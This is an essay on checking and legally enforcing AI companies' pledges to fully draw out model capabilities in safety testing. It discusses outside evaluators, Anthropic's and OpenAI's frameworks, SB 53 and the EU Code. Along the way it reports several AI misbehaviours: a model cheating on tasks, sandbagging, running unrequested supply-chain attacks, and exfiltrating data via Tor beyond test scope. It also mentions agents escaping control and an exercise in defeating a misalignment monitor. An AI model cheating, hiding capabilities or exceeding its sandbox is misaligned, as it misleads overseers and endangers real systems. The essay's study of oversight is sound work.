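Failed attempts never settle the matter, though they can make under-elicitation less likely. Let p be the probability, before any outside testing, that a much better method exists, and q the chance that a given team would find it. If n teams work independently and all fail, the probability that the method exists falls to:

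p(1 − q)^n / [p(1 − q)^n + 1 − p]

With p at 50% and q at 30%, five failures bring the probability down to about 14%, and ten bring it down to about 3%. But if the better method is fine-tuning and the company doesn't let any of the teams fine-tune the model, q is zero, and the probability is still 50% after a hundred failures. One team with better access can therefore provide more evidence than many teams working under the same restrictions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. He finds it "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much beyond a test's specific settings.

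### Checking the procedure and checking the result

An auditor can often tell from records whether a company followed a procedure. For example, if the company pledged to test a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, the auditor can check which version the testers ran. It is harder to tell whether the testers drew out enough of the model's capabilities. That usually takes an expert who can judge their methods or, better, try others.

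Under version 3.4 of its policy, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic will pay a third party about once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. It limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report every three to six months, disclosed each redaction, and gave the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. The reviewer would have no reason to assess the quality of the prompts in a virology test.

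This kind of review would have been more useful under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, when a reviewer could have asked for records of the basic fine-tuning and of the tests without safety training. The current version contains very little elicitation procedure to check. A yearly review could still catch lapses like the late tests of 2024 without relying on Anthropic to report them.

### Public reports

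With only a system card or risk report, an outsider can check whether the company claims to have done what it promised. In *STREAM* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for how such reports describe tests for chemical and biological dangers, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Companies that follow it would state, among other things, which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active and which elicitation techniques they used. A three-page template makes compliance easier.

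A reader with this information could check a fixed list of techniques item by item, and a specialist might notice that a scaffold was out of date. The Astra card has some of this detail, including scores from before and after the correction for refusals. But even a report that follows STREAM perfectly is still the company's own account. If the testers made a mistake without noticing, the report won't mention it, and readers will have no runs of their own to compare with the company's.

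### Testing through an ordinary account

Anyone with an account can try new prompts, build a better scaffold, or make more attempts at each task. Outsiders can therefore directly check promises about scaffolding, such as OpenAI's promise to use the best scaffolds currently available. If a team scored much higher on a public hacking test with its own scaffold than with the company's, it would have good evidence that the company's was not the best.

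An outsider who evaluates a model without the company's involvement doesn't need its approval to publish. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three such evaluations from 2025, which METR ran on Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models. The developers couldn't have delayed or edited the results.

Testing the public model works poorly for the capabilities that companies worry about most, and it comes too late to affect the release. Someone who asks a public model for help with a pathogen will mostly meet refusals and filters, so a low score may show only that the safeguards work. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations on early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams tested for long autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments and hacking. Early access lets outsiders find a problem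 before the public can use the model, but the company decides who gets it and for how long.

### Models with fewer refusals and filters

OpenAI gave METR (2026) unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR could test both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. It also received a setup guide for Codex. This access lets an outsider check whether refusals are hiding a capability, which an ordinary customer can't do.

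METR tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, but Sol's cheating left it with three very different estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

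The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as a success credits the model with weeks of skilled work when it may only have found the answer in hidden code. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It would probably be best to close the loophole and rerun the task, as METR's 2024 guidelines suggest for failures that a small fix would remove.

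METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it can't independently confirm that OpenAI's elicitation was adequate, because the scores OpenAI shared would be too low if its elicitation had been poor.

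OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

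AISI has a different kind of access. Companies often run a model alongside classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can switch these filters off to measure what the model itself can do. The model may still refuse dangerous requests, since switching off a filter doesn't retrain it.

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (TNW, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3%.

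This test measured what Astra tends to do rather than the most it can do, but it still sets a minimum for its ability. A model that completes an attack unprompted in 29% of runs would presumably succeed at least as often if asked to. The result fits Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity but doesn't help check the lower ratings for biology and AI self-improvement.

### Fine-tuning access

An outsider who can train the model can check how capable it would become if someone stole its weights and trained it, and whether it is sandbagging. The other kinds of testing can't check either. Training on a correct demonstration exposed Cedar's sandbagging in AISI's auditing game. METR doesn't list fine-tuning among the forms of access OpenAI gave it for Sol.

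Everyone has this access to models with public weights. Anyone who fine-tunes gpt-oss and gets a much higher hacking score than OpenAI did can show that OpenAI's worst-case estimate was too low. But few groups can afford a serious attempt, so a year without a successful challenge could mean that the estimate was right, or that nobody with the necessary equipment tried.

A company could offer something similar for a closed model without handing over the weights. An outsider would supply worked solutions, the company would train a copy of the model on them, and the outsider would test the result. This would be a good check on the "conservative upper bound" in OpenAI's rule about sandbagging. If training on solutions that OpenAI had never seen raised the score above that bound, the bound was too low.

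### Unredacted evidence

Some outsiders read the company's private evidence instead of testing the model. For a review of a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer with this material can check which techniques the testers used, whether they followed their own rules, and whether the conclusion follows from the results.

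METR (2026) also received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR published reviews of two versions, one from 11 February and a later one it received on 3 March. It said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version.

METR has criticised Anthropic despite having private access. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

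The report also relied on Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability, which the public version only summarised. METR had seen some of this private evidence through other work with the company, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Elicitation matters most in those tests, so members of the public who read both documents still couldn't tell how hard Anthropic had tried to draw out the model's full capabilities.

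Readers also need to know what a company has removed from a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, a reader can't tell a complete report from one that a company has cut.

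### When Anthropic has to seek outside review

Anthropic's policy covers outside review in more detail than elicitation. Under version 3.4, at least one outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance) can decide that a report meets this definition.

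These conditions work badly as a check on elicitation. If Anthropic's testers miss a capability, the company may conclude that the model is below the threshold, and then it doesn't have to bring in an outside reviewer who might notice the mistake, even if the report is heavily redacted. Since version 3.2, the Trust can request a review of any report, including one like this, but the review may be private.

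The terms of a compulsory review are strong. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost and size, but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic handled the review.

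The reviewers consider whether the report has enough information and how rigorous its reasoning is, so they could object that a weak test can't support a low rating. But the policy entitles them only to read the report and perhaps get answers to follow-up questions. They can't insist on testing the model themselves, so a reviewer who suspected that a better scaffold would double the score would have no way to show it.

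Anthropic has sought more review than this minimum. On 20 October, METR published a review of the August 2026 report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator working inside a company could watch elicitation as it happens, read the failed runs and ask the testers why they stopped. This could help the evaluator check even a promise of sincere effort, which depends on what the staff expected to work.

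In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

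Anthropic has since come fairly close to its promise with one evaluator. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover.

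Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. In October, that tier included SecureBio, which was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Outsiders with ordinary accounts can do less on this subject than on any other, so SecureBio's findings matter a great deal for judging elicitation. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

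Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

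OpenAI announced four pilot arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions for confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
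| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they don't meet Altman's promise. They are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluator's team.

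The pilots' topics limit outside checks on an elicitation pledge more than the missing Slack messages do. All four pilots concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would catch misbehaviour, and none will check whether OpenAI tried hard enough to draw out a model's skill in biology or AI research. Apollo's work could still help indirectly, because Astra's lower ratings depend partly on evidence that the model isn't inclined to sandbag.

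Even good access may not be enough for a small team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Similarly, in the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, three researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

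A small team can achieve more with a narrow task. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour, and found several new weaknesses. In a similar exercise for elicitation, two people might have three weeks to beat the company's score on its most important biology test.

### Why companies limit access

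The companies' main concern is trade secrets. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff might carry proprietary information to rivals. The companies discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, and METR considers it fair for developers to check reports for sensitive technical details. But information a company regards as a trade secret may also be important for judging risk. For example, an outsider who finds that a new training method sharply improves a model may be unable to explain the finding without describing the method.

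METR's agreement with Anthropic is a good compromise because it protects confidential information without hiding that something has been left out. Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI, which agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this agreement an essential part of the pilot.

Security is a stronger reason for limiting access to a reduced-refusal model or one without filters. In July, AISI ran a hacking test with live internet access and the classifiers off, and on 28 July its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving Sol. On 1 October, AISI described the security changes it had made since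 and the work that remained. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests had also reached real systems, so keeping outsiders away doesn't remove the danger. It is better addressed by having outsiders work in a secure room at the company, as OpenAI's new protocols provide, than by refusing them access.

Companies also want to control what their staff tell evaluators. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against mistakes, since an engineer may misremember how a test worked. It also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm an embarrassing fact, although Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

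Employees may be reluctant to speak in any case. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, an engineer who knows a test used a poor scaffold now has a reason to keep quiet about it.

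Anthropic reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports on the grounds that these evaluators are still learning how its models work. An inexperienced team could mistake a fault in its own software for a weakness in the model, but Anthropic could address such a mistake by publishing a reply beside the report, without needing a veto.

None of these concerns justifies withholding the basic facts about elicitation. If an outside team gets 60% on a test where the company got 20%, it can publish both scores, the number of attempts and the kind of access it had, without revealing prompts, dangerous recipes or how the company trained the model.

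## When a voluntary pledge becomes legally enforceable

If an outsider shows that a company tested a model badly, the company may suffer only embarrassment. But California has been able to fine the largest developers for breaking their own safety frameworks since 1 January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching the EU's AI Act since August. California enforces whatever the company wrote in its framework, while the AI Act imposes its own duties, which a company can't escape by promising less.

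### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a promise acquires legal force in four steps:

1. A company trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it counts as a "large frontier developer".
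2. The company must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe.
3. It must "implement" and "comply with" that framework.
4. If it doesn't, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

None of the ten matters covers how hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities. The word "elicit" appears only in the definitions of a critical safety incident, which exclude a model's deception during a test designed to elicit it. The first matter, how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", is the closest the Act comes to an outside standard. A company could meet that requirement by describing an approach that incorporates very little of those standards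 and practices.

SB 53 therefore requires a company to follow its own text, but doesn't require any particular level of elicitation. Suppose one company promises to fine-tune every new model before judging it safe and once forgets, while another promises only "appropriate" evaluations and never fine-tunes anything. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though the first tests its models better. An earlier California bill would have required safety testing of some models before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

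SB 53 also gives some legal force to what a company writes outside its framework, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company claimed in a system card that its testers had used a reduced-refusal model and they hadn't, the Attorney General could sue even if the framework never mentioned refusals. But the ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company wouldn't be liable for saying it had used a good scaffold if it wrongly but reasonably believed that it had. A California Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The lower figure is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which the framework duty begins, although the Act doesn't define what counts as one violation.

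With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A company that makes a specific elicitation pledge must therefore also report how it carried out the pledge. It can redact trade secrets and some other details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator could still ask for it.

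The company can also drop an elicitation pledge by changing its framework. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the Act sets no test for whether the justification is good. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, says the law ensures that developers can't abandon their transparency practices "quietly".

Breaches may be revealed by staff, since few outsiders see the tests. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that probably includes many of the people who run dangerous-capability evaluations. They can report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. The Act doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, so an engineer who knows that a test used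 a poor scaffold has clearer protection when telling the Attorney General than when telling an evaluator such as METR.

### How the EU Code acquires legal force

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, whether or not they sign the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they meet such duties, while other companies must show it another way.

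Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and OpenAI were among the signatories the Commission listed in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers elicitation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can't fine a signatory just for breaking a promise in the Code. But a signatory that ignored the clause on state-of-the-art elicitation would lose its easiest way to prove compliance with the Act, and the Commission could ask what it had done instead. Meta refused to sign the Code but still has a duty to evaluate its models. It has no agreed account of what a good evaluation involves, which could help or hurt it in a dispute.

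There seems to have been no public fine under these powers yet, so nobody knows how much testing the Commission will demand in practice.

### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary safety framework and a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI published its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses its Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

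Most of OpenAI's elicitation pledge is missing from the legal document:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Test a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals | No commitment |
| System settings | Use the highest-capability tier | No commitment |
| Scaffolds | Use the best presently available | Recognises that better scaffolds add uncertainty |
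| Fine-tuning | Use it if attackers will have that access | No commitment |
| Sandbagging | May use a conservative upper bound if elicitation can't overcome it | No rule for adjusting scores |
| One-time elicitation | Treat as a lower bound | Treat as a lower bound |
| Safety margin | Not in the elicitation clause | Include "appropriate" margins |

In the newer document, OpenAI commits to "state-of-the-art evaluations", which could include strong elicitation, but it names no technique or amount of effort. It also lets itself conclude that a model hasn't reached a threshold based partly on "scalable" tests that stand in for the real danger. This is an inability argument, and little in the legally binding text ensures that its second premise holds, namely that the score is close to what an attacker could get.

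In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to test a model that hardly ever refuses. If that framework were the binding text, the Attorney General could ask whether OpenAI kept this promise by correcting for the biology questions that Astra refused. The question wouldn't arise under the Frontier Governance Framework, which contains no such promise.

The legal document is stronger in one place, where OpenAI says it will include safety margins. As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were. But for harmful manipulation, it expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand, so better elicitation would make little difference to that risk.

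OpenAI has also simplified the Code's exception to the six-month updates. OpenAI's version applies if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, even if its propensities or affordances have. A new tool changes a model's affordances, so OpenAI could give a model better tools and still use its own exception. It separately promises to update its report if new uses or integrations seriously undermine the basis for accepting a model's risks.

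### Anthropic's compliance document

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said the framework would be its legal document and the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. California can therefore enforce an elicitation duty through the framework only if the framework itself includes one, regardless of the "significant effort" promised in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's announcement describes a tiered system for evaluating models but doesn't mention elicitation.

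The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy. According to Anthropic, it includes cyber offense, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation, none of which currently has a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone who read only the voluntary policy would miss cyberattacks, the risk that has caused the companies the most trouble in 2026.

A court might not accept the division between the two documents. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy qualifies, whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic could respond by citing a footnote in version 3.4, where it explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and handles statutory definitions, such as the one in SB 53, in separate documents.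 OpenAI similarly notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. No court has yet decided whether such wording keeps a voluntary policy outside the law.

### Whether penalties lead to weaker promises

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to write commitments that are hard to break. The first public accusation under SB 53 shows how this could work. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against behaviour such as sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities, and that OpenAI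 didn't appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI also argued in its defence that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI's tests failed to draw out enough of the new model's autonomy, OpenAI would have avoided the safeguards because of a flawed result and then relied on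 that result as its legal defence. To prove a violation, the Attorney General would probably have to show that the tests were inadequate, and the only standard for that in SB 53 is the company's own.

OpenAI published its less detailed legal document about three months later. This sequence is consistent with the theory that companies write less when their words can cost them money. It doesn't prove the theory, because OpenAI kept the detailed pledge in its voluntary framework and its legal document also had to satisfy the EU Code.

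Anthropic's record fits the theory less well. It designated a separate legal document before SB 53 took effect, then removed the specific elicitation requirements from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. By then, Anthropic considered the policy outside SB 53's framework duty, so fear of the law's penalty is a poor explanation for the change.

The fine is also too small to give companies much reason to draft cautiously. If a specific promise carried a 10% risk of one maximum penalty, it would cost the company $100,000 on average, which is little for a business with revenue above $500 million. Bad publicity or a larger lawsuit would be a better reason. So far, there is stronger evidence that companies have moved their specific promises out of the binding documents than that SB 53 made them drop those promises.

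The usual answer to the incentive problem is to set minimum requirements in law. If every developer had to test a reduced-refusal model, a company would gain nothing by deleting its own promise to do so. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained to Nolan that SB 53 requires very little, since a company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed. The EU Code shows that stricter minimum requirements are possible.

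METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. It requires state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, safety margins, and lighter tests each time effective compute doubles. In the August 2025 version, a model would reach one cyber tier if an "elicited" version of it could solve, half the time, challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. A company using that definition couldn't say a model was below the tier based only on tests with a plain prompt. METR put the text in the public domain, so a company that wants to promise more can copy it, although METR doesn't present it as what developers should do in the absence of regulation.

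Requiring minimum content has limits too. OpenAI's public document serves as a summary for the EU Code but doesn't repeat the Code's elicitation clause, and the public can't tell whether the fuller version does. Legislators may also set a poor minimum. Anthropic has argued for public reporting that doesn't lock in particular technical methods, and Anthropic (2026), a policy proposal written mainly for the US federal government, describes the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as young. That is a reason to keep lists of techniques out of a statute, but a law could still require companies to test without refusals and disclose how many attempts they allowed.

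### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. The Next Web reports that OpenAI backed both states' laws and that their requirements are stronger than California's. The Illinois audits could affect testing effort more than another duty to publish a framework would, because an auditor can compare a company's records with its promises. But if auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, one like OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework would give them little elicitation procedure to check.

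The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not make the pledge legally enforceable. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed it, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary commitment to "robust internal controls". The accord also provides for outside auditors. A company could use the internal controls to make sure its testers follow the elicitation pledge, but it could also leave testing effort out of them.

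Federal policy could instead weaken the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state legislation on AI safety, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress passed a weaker national law that replaced the states' rules, companies could no longer be legally required to follow their own frameworks.

### Enforcement so far

California doesn't seem to have sought a penalty under SB 53 against a company for violating its own framework. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

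OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. An expert told Fortune (2026) that extending the law could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The change would make testing safer but wouldn't require companies to test more thoroughly.

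State officials have turned to older laws instead. A coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

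Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single breach. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

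In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court had ruled on the claims when the state filed them.

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalty, but four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. They argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand.

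In its case, the state argues that a company can be liable for its public assurances about safety, whether or not they appear in its SB 53 framework. If that argument succeeds, moving a promise into a voluntary document may not protect a company that breaks it. An elicitation pledge, such as a promise to use the best available scaffolds, could support a claim of deception if the company knowingly used a worse one. Companies would then have a reason to make their voluntary pledges vaguer too.

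The suit could also make companies more cautious about how they test their models. One of the state's complaints is that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it experiments with its models. Thorough elicitation requires this, so a company worried about liability might leave the model's refusals in place, take away its tools or shorten the runs, and so record less capability. But Bonta's main objection, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight. A company can answer that objection by improving containment and monitoring, without making the elicitation less thorough.
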